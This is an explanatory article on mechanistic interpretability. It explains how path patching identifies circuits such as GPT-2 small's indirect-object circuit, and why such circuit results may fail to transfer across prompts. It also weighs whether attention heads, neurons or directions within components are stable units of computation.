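# Why path patching results can fail to transfer, and whether heads and neurons are stable units of computation

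## How path patching finds a circuit of heads and neurons

Path patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts work. A researcher runs a language model on two nearly identical prompts and copies the output of one part from one run into the other. The copied value can travel only along a chosen route, and the researcher measures how much the model's answer changes. By repeating this many times, researchers identify a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that they take to produce the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, picks the right name to finish a sentence. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applied it to Gemma-2-2B,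 which has about two billion parameters, because this kind of patching takes so much computation on a model with 70 billion.

A circuit is found using a particular set of prompts, and it may describe the model poorly on others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave models a list of items and the boxes that hold them, then asked what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. The same circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Across four tasks and three models, none much above 8 billion parameters, they compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

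Circuits found on single prompts can transfer worse. In GPT-2, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) ran the circuit for one prompt on another prompt of the same task. The full model gave the right answer a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong answer, while the circuit gave it a probability 0.22 lower. The two prompts' circuits shared only about 13% of their combined connections. This result comes from one pair of prompts, so it doesn't establish how often transfer fails this badly. One possible reason for the failure is that the circuit's components, usually whole attention heads, do different jobs in different sentences.

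### From a transformer to a graph

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token's position as the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. The stream does no processing of its own. Each part takes a linear projection of the stream as its input ("reads" it) and adds its own output back in ("writes" to it). In GPT-2 small, which has twelve heads to a layer, one layer does this:

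new stream = old stream + head 0 + head 1 + … + head 11 + MLP block

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one, and the match between the query and each key determines how much weight each position gets. The head then combines the values from these positions using those weights and writes the result into the current position's stream. An earlier part of the model can influence a head by changing its queries, keys or values, and a careful experiment tests the three separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up, so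 a researcher can treat each head as a separate object.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It uses a matrix to map the stream to a wider hidden layer, typically four times as wide, applies a non-linear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back to the stream's width. The coordinates of the hidden layer are the block's neurons.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any part contains a separate term from every earlier part. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph with one node for each part and an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks (*MechRL*, 2026). Adding one node for the input and one for the output gives 158 nodes and 11,611 edges, or 32,491 edges if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs.

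Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) point out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that one can split or merge nodes in this graph and still have a correct graph of the same computation. Published studies have chosen different nodes. Of the seven that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, one used whole layers, one used heads and neurons, two used heads alone, and three used heads and MLP blocks. Researchers choose the nodes before any patching, so an experiment on heads can only return a circuit made of heads.

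### Patching one activation

The idea of treating a head as a link in a causal chain slightly predates path patching. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed it from statistics, where it applies to cases such as a drug that affects a patient both directly and through a side effect. Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

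They split the intervention in two to measure what one internal part contributes. For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set only that part to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". For the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the part at its "nurse" value. They tried this on attention heads and on single coordinates of a layer's vector, which they called neurons, though the word now more often means a coordinate inside an MLP block. On a related set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, intervening on 10 heads of GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Effects concentrated in so few heads are a reason to look for a small circuit.

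Activation patching is another name for the indirect-effect experiment. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". You run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its activations. You then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP block, with the stored value. You check the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", and repeat this for every block. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that block carries information that differs between the two prompts.

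Path patching can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English statements about a landmark's location, so this pair can't reveal the parts that handle English or the parts that handle locations. If the source is instead an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure finds where the model keeps track of the language. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that the altered prompt largely defines the task. Researchers usually call the prompt that elicits the behaviour the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. They can copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one (noising) or from the clean run into the corrupted one (denoising), and the two can give different answers.

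In ordinary patching, the patched activation goes into the residual stream, where every later component can read it. If patching head A changes the answer, A may have acted through a later head B, or it may have acted directly while B read A's output and boosted or damped it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases.

### Patching one path

Path patching separates them. Wang and colleagues choose a sending head and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final state of the residual stream. They then follow these steps:

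1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and on the clean prompt, and store all activations from both runs.
2. Run the clean prompt again. Hold every attention head at its stored clean value except the sender, which gets its corrupted value.
3. Let the MLP blocks and the normalisation steps recompute as usual, and store what the receiver would now get as its input.
4. Run the clean prompt one last time, with the receiver's input replaced by that stored value. Everything after the receiver recomputes normally.
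5. Measure the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one, and compare it with that of the untouched clean run. Wang and colleagues averaged this over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Holding the outputs of the other heads fixed confines the change to the chosen route, because none of those heads can pass it on.

In a toy example with made-up numbers, head A outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. It adds its output directly to the answer with weight 1. It also sends its output to head B, which doubles that output and adds the result to the answer.

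| Run | A's direct contribution | B's contribution | Answer score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 6 | 9 | – |
| A patched for all readers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the path from A to the answer | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Only the path from A to B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Ordinary activation patching gives the total effect, 6. Path patching splits this into 2 that goes straight to the answer and 4 that goes through B. The two parts add up to the total because everything in the example is linear. A real transformer is not linear, so its parts may not add up this way.

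Now suppose that B is an MLP block. Wang and colleagues' procedure recomputes MLP blocks in step 3, so B would fall to 2 during the test of the "direct" path, and the test would give a direct effect of 6. The network is unchanged, and only the choice of nodes differs. In their results, "direct" therefore means "through no other attention head".

The researchers concentrated on heads because the task requires moving information between positions, and only heads do that. The MLP blocks also contribute. The model could still mostly do the task when the researchers knocked out any one of the blocks after the first layer, but knocking out all of those blocks together reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, which means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The edges of a circuit found this way can therefore include MLP computation that the diagram doesn't show.

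Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method from one sender and one receiver to any set of paths through any graph. Take a network of two layers whose output is f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. They give each path its own copy of the input, feed the original prompt to the paths that a hypothesis marks as important, and feed a different prompt to all the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay where it was. Wang and colleagues corrupt the path of interest and look for damage. Here the researcher corrupts everything else and hopes for none. The score is

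proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant paths corrupted) / (average change with all paths corrupted)

They tested path patching on induction heads in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLP blocks. Induction heads continue repeated text, for example by raising the score of "athan" after "Nathan … N". The baseline was the claim that the model's two induction heads don't matter at all. Relative to that baseline, the textbook account of the mechanism explained 28.2% of the behaviour, and adding paths over several rounds raised the figure to 73.5%. Part of the gap came from a head that continued repeated sequences but also boosted earlier words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. In full generality, the method takes a lot of compute because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left experiments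 on separate paths out of their study for that reason.

### The circuit for indirect objects

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task Wang and colleagues started with. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. For corrupted prompts, the researchers kept the sentence but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats and no answer stands out.

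The researchers worked backwards from the output, first patching the path from each head to the final logits. Patching three of these paths, from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching two others caused a rise. The three heads attend mostly to "Mary", and multiplying out their weights showed that they copy whatever name they attend to more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called them Name Movers. To find what steers these heads to "Mary" and away from "John", they patched paths into the heads' queries and found four more heads. Patching paths into the values of those four led to heads that detect the repeated "John", and patching paths into the keys of some of these detectors led to heads that attend to the previous token.

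| Group | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
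| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are knocked out |

That makes 26 heads in seven groups. Together they carry out a procedure that a person could follow: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and say the other. Some heads belong to their groups less clearly than others. The researchers called heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" members because their attention spreads over other words too, and they picked the eight backup heads with a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

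### Scoring a circuit

To check a circuit, a researcher switches off everything outside it and sees whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues switched a head off by replacing its output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name repeats and keeps what all the sentences share, such as their grammar. They defined faithfulness as a difference:

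|F(M) − F(C)|

The average logit difference, F, was 3.56 for the full model, M. The circuit running alone, C, differed from that by 0.46, or 13%, so people usually say the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

Later work mostly uses a ratio. The simplest is F(C) / F(M), which gives the 87% at once. Mueller and colleagues, like Rai and colleagues, first subtract a baseline:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

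Here m is again a logit difference, and m(∅) is its value when every part of the network is switched off. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The score is above 1 when the circuit outperforms the model and below 0 when it does worse than the empty circuit. The two formulas can give different scores for the same circuit. If a model scored 3.56, its circuit 3.10 and the empty circuit 1.00, the simple ratio would be 0.87 and the corrected one 0.82.

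These scores are all averages, so a circuit that overshoots on half of the prompts and undershoots on the other half may score near 1. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences. They also found that the 87% figure varies a good deal with the ablation method, exceeding 100% under some methods. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the prompts and ablation method used.

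### Stable units and three kinds of transfer

Patching results and faithfulness scores can't be assumed to hold for other prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results hold only for the prompts in the experiment, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the same warning about path patching. Calling head 9.9 "a Name Mover" without mentioning the prompts used to label it assumes that the head is a stable unit, meaning a node that does the same job on new inputs, so that its measured role predicts its role on those inputs.

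Wang and colleagues ran a partial check of this on repeated sequences of random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 again attended to the previous token more than any other heads did, and 5.5 and 6.9 again behaved like induction heads, but head 0.10 showed no sign of detecting duplicates. The output of induction heads elsewhere helps predict the next word of a repeated passage, while in the IOI circuit it gives later heads the position of the first "John". Whether an induction head does the same job in both cases therefore depends on whether "job" means its attention pattern, which is the same, or how its output is used, which differs.

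Studies of transfer test at least three separate things.

A researcher can score a finished circuit on other prompts for the same task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using IOI sentences that mention "Mary" twice. On those sentences, the circuit's logit difference was 1.285 times the model's. Rai and colleagues also make comparisons of this kind.

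A researcher can also find a circuit for each of two tasks and compare them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (about 78%) were the same. This overlap measures only which heads recur, so showing that a shared head does the same thing in both tasks takes further experiments. The IOI circuit's inhibition heads, for instance, were also active on the colour questions, but they spread their signal over several colours and slightly hurt the model's answer.

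The last kind of transfer moves a single activation from one prompt into another to test whether it has the effect its content would predict. Wang and colleagues took the output of the S-Inhibition heads from sentences with the same word order but random names and put it into the original sentences. The logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When they took the output from sentences in which the first two names had changed places, the difference fell to −0.99, and the model tended to answer "John". The activation evidently carried a position to avoid, and the Name Movers used it even when it came from a sentence about other people. The source and target sentences followed the same template, though, and an activation that works across different names may still lose its effect in a prompt with a different structure.

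## The case for heads, MLP blocks and neurons as the units

Many researchers use heads, MLP blocks and neurons as their nodes because these are the parts a transformer computes with. The model's architecture defines these units, so two laboratories that study head 9.9 of GPT-2 small are studying the same component.

The main alternative is to train a second network to find the units. The most common kind, a sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions called features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that this rewriting is only approximate and that one concept may be split over several features. They add that following a model through its training this way takes extra computation. They write that "it seems prudent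 to exhaust the neuron basis first" until researchers know more about what the true features look like.

Patching a whole component also assumes little about how the model encodes information. The researcher copies a head's entire output, so the patch carries the relevant information whether it lies along one direction, along many, or in some non-linear form. Patching a single direction requires finding the right one first. But a whole-component patch can't show which part of the output mattered.

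These arguments make heads and neurons a sensible place to start, but they don't show that a head has the same function on new prompts. Merullo and colleagues tested that more directly by using the circuit for one task to predict how to repair the model's performance on another.

### Repairing one task with another task's circuit

Merullo and colleagues argue that if a model used separate components for every task, having a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the model itself. To test whether a model does this, they reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium and applied path patching to a second task, Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Across 1,000 prompts, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three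 colours, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

For the corrupted prompts, the researchers asked about a different object in the same list. Working back from the output, they found mover heads that attend to the colours and copy one into the answer. Three "content gatherer" heads give the mover heads information about which object the question concerns. When the researchers blocked these three from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Blocking three random heads from the same layers in the same way left it at 49.9%. Earlier in the model, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the object in the question has appeared before.

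Most of this circuit is also in the IOI circuit, which explains the 78% overlap. The colour circuit also has the three content gatherers, and the IOI circuit also has three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, 19.1. In IOI, 19.1 attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. On the colour task, the inhibition heads' signal was too spread out to help, and 19.1 mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is idle.

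This suggested that making the four heads attend to the wrong colours would help the model, if the heads still had the same effect as in IOI on whatever they attended to. The researchers overrode the heads' attention at the final position so that half of it went to each of the two wrong colours.

| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
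| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The model made no new mistakes after the repair. But the higher accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers needed the right answer to choose which colours the heads would suppress. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing its attention to the wrong answers was bound to help.

The inhibition heads are a better test because they act mainly by steering later heads. On the 496 prompts the model already got right, the repair reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average and increased their attention to the right colour by 2.7%. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer before the repair tended to gain the most from it, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The link between these two groups of heads,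 which researchers first worked out on sentences about people and gifts, therefore held on questions about coloured objects.

The inhibition heads still don't meet the definition of a stable unit. Without intervention, they didn't do their IOI job on the colour task, so a prediction of their role there based on IOI would have been wrong. Their output had the same effect in both tasks only after the researchers corrected their attention. The mover heads did better, since many of the same heads copied names in one task and colours in the other without intervention.

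The overlap shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of XL's top IOI heads still copied what they attended to on the colour questions, and one still suppressed it. A head can keep its role but have less effect on the answer, so counting shared heads may understate how stable heads are. These two tasks also call for a similar strategy, and the overlap was much lower with less similar tasks, such as completing a date range with a later year.

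*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same kinds of components appeared at similar points in training across model sizes, and the algorithm they carried out persisted, although the individual heads that filled these roles could change. This supports stable algorithms more than stable heads, but heads that change roles during training may still have fixed roles in the finished model.

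### Circuits made of neurons

A head is a large unit and could easily do two jobs. Neurons are much smaller, but most researchers had given up on them as nodes because a circuit seemed to need too many. Arora and colleagues attribute part of this impression to earlier studies that compared learned features with the coordinates of an MLP block's output instead of with its neurons. A matrix mixes the neurons together to produce those coordinates. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

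They also changed how they choose the neurons. Patching each neuron separately would take a run of the model for every neuron at every token, so they estimate its effect instead:

score = (activation on the clean prompt − activation on the corrupted prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 on the clean one, and the gradient is 0.2. The neuron's score is then (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3.

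Gradients can mislead in a deep non-linear network, so the method they use, RelP, computes them on a linearised version of the model. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the non-linear factor inside each MLP block at their values on the current prompt. An MLP block in Llama also multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input, and RelP halves the gradient there to avoid counting the same contribution twice. RelP takes one backward pass through the model, while the usual alternative, integrated gradients, took ten in their set-up.

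The researchers tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". For each of four sentence templates, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of prompts, then scored the circuit on 40 new pairs by running the original model with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating those neurons instead removed nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

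The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and it leaves out the attention heads, which ran as normal. The connections were far less sparse than the nodes. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to get past 80% faithfulness. Because the new pairs followed the old templates, the test doesn't show that the circuit would work on other kinds of sentence.

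Their second task is a closer test of whether a neuron has a fixed role. They gave 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Answering the Dallas question requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Using RelP, they identified 257 neurons for this question, then selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had found matching groups in a different model using learned features.

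Arora and colleagues checked the labels by multiplying each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling five of the six groups changed the top answer in the way their labels suggested, while scaling the "state" group didn't change it. They had chosen the 23 neurons by hand and the constant separately for each group, so the test shows that labels can predict the effect of scaling a group, but it doesn't show how often labels chosen in advance would do so.

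They then varied the strength of one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions. On most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron evidently did much the same job for many different states, as a stable unit should, though all the questions had the same form.

### Goodfire's defence of single neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, offered a broader defence in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks". He is partly arguing against himself. In 2019, he and Chris Olah studied an image-recognition network, InceptionV1, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, called polysemantic, helped persuade the field of superposition, the idea that networks represent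 unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they run out of neurons. If that were so, the other concepts a neuron responds to would be arbitrary, and researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study the network.

Cammarata now thinks he and others misread this evidence. The original example of superposition was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons and was expected to be recovered later. He says no later part of the network recovers it. He blames InceptionV1's messy last layer on its architecture and on weak tools. In a network with the same size and training data but newer architectural improvements, he finds 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

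He proposes, as an alternative to superposition, that a neuron's later functions develop from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of what activates this neuron would look arbitrary to someone who hadn't watched it develop.

For language models, he relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model several times larger than those in most circuit studies. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%. He warns that the new figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one calls a single job.

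A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its MLP sub-blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a text was a passage that activated the neuron or random text.

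Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the earlier parts of the model that caused them and the later parts that used them. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron that also has a rare role involving tornadoes. Such a neuron would look like a stable unit in any experiment whose prompts never mention tornadoes.

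Whether a neuron seems to do one job also depends on whether one looks at its triggers or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The triggers have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". Neurons look much more single-purpose when judged by output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

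*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two objections to Goodfire's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. A more specific challenge concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell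 from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear job, a circuit in a large model could still have too many neurons for a person to follow.

### What the view predicts

If heads and neurons are the right units, a node that two related tasks share should play the same role in both, responding to the same kind of thing and having the same effect through its output. A mover head identified in a task about names should also copy colours, and a "say a capital" neuron should push towards a capital however the question is worded. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium met the prediction about output but not the one about what they respond to.

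## The case for directions and subspaces inside components

The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium may have looked unstable because a whole head is too large a unit. A head's output is a vector, and different parts of that vector may carry different information. Many researchers therefore look for units inside the components. The simplest is a direction, which assigns a fixed weight to each coordinate of the vector. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding the results (the dot product) measures how much of the vector lies along that direction. Several directions span a subspace. A neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the rest.

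If this view is right, results for whole heads can fail to transfer because patching a head moves several pieces of information at once, and the model may use them differently on a new prompt.

### Heads and neurons with several jobs

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about interpreting single neurons. BERT is a Google language model that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The paper called single coordinates of this vector neurons and looked at the sentences that gave each one its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets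 could easily have given the neuron the wrong label.

On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, where neighbouring sentences resemble one another anyway. Random directions appeared meaningful about as often as neurons did. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets drawn at random. Switching from neurons to directions therefore doesn't solve the problem without a way to find the right directions.

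Some of BERT's neurons did have a consistent meaning. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as a neuron's value rose. This held for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs in any one dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. The researchers didn't change any activations, so they measured what triggers a neuron, not what effect it has.

Interventions provide some evidence that a single attention head can do several unrelated jobs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* and estimated that at least 90% do. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits that appeared earlier, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. When they switched off the heads in layer 10 one at a time, losing 10.2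 hurt the model's predictions most on both kinds of text.

Head 10.2 is also one of the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit. Completing web addresses is harder to group with copying names than copying digits is, since both kinds of copying could count as the same job. The 90% estimate is less certain than the result for 10.2 because it relies on a person's judgment of whether ten learned features for each head were related.

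### Why a neuron responds to unrelated things

A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the model's features don't line up with its individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature activates both neurons in different proportions. A researcher can recover each feature exactly from the right weighted sum of the two neurons' activations, but neither neuron represents a single feature.

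*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why features line up with coordinates in some parts of a network more than in others. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing the model's behavior. In an MLP block's hidden layer, the non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons. The paper calls such coordinates a privileged basis. This makes neurons a more plausible unit than coordinates of the residual stream, but it doesn't guarantee that features will line up with neurons.

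A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

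Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If each has length 1, a feature active at strength 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each neighbour. The network can tolerate this because it rarely has to represent two features at once and its non-linear function can filter out weak readings. Rare features are therefore natural candidates for superposition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

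Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and Cammarata now doubts that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in those networks. But the case for directions doesn't depend on superposition, because neurons are the wrong unit whenever features don't align with individual neurons.

### How patching a whole head can mislead

Suppose a head's output carries two features, f and g. On the clean prompt, f is +1 and g is 0. On the corrupted prompt, f is −1 and g is 2. Task A's answer depends on f alone, and task B's answer depends on f + g.

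| What the researcher patches | f | g | Score on task A | Change | Score on task B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| The whole head | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| f only | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| g only | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | +2 |

A researcher who patches whole heads would include this head in the circuit for task A but not for task B, because in task B the change in g cancels the change in f. But both tasks use f in the same way. Patching f alone lowers the score by 2 on both, so the result for f transfers between the tasks even though the result for the whole head doesn't.

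The result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. If g had stayed at 0 on the corrupted prompt, patching the whole head would also have lowered both scores by 2, and the head would have looked like a stable unit.

### Causal abstraction

In a real model, the researcher doesn't know f and g in advance. One way to look for them is to start by guessing what algorithm the model follows. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a network. It uses a high-level causal model, which expresses the proposed algorithm as a few variables and the rules that connect them, and an alignment, which assigns each variable to some part of the network.

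Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. In the high-level model, V1 holds the first input, V2 holds the second, and the answer is V1 AND V2. The network receives each input as 1 (true) or 0 (false) and computes, with rounded weights:

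h1 = 0.94 × input 1 − 0.34 × input 2

h2 = 0.34 × input 1 + 0.94 × input 2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

An output above 0 means "true", and the network gets all four possible inputs right. The obvious alignment assigns V1 to neuron h1 and V2 to neuron h2.

An interchange intervention tests this alignment. The researcher takes a base input, here (false, true), and a source input, (true, true), and gives V1 the value it has on the source. The algorithm now computes true AND true and outputs "true". The same swap in the network sets h1 to its source value of 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false". The network and the algorithm agree on every ordinary input but disagree after the swap, so this alignment is wrong.

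For larger networks, researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tested

An IIA of 1 means that the algorithm predicted the network's answer after every swap tested.

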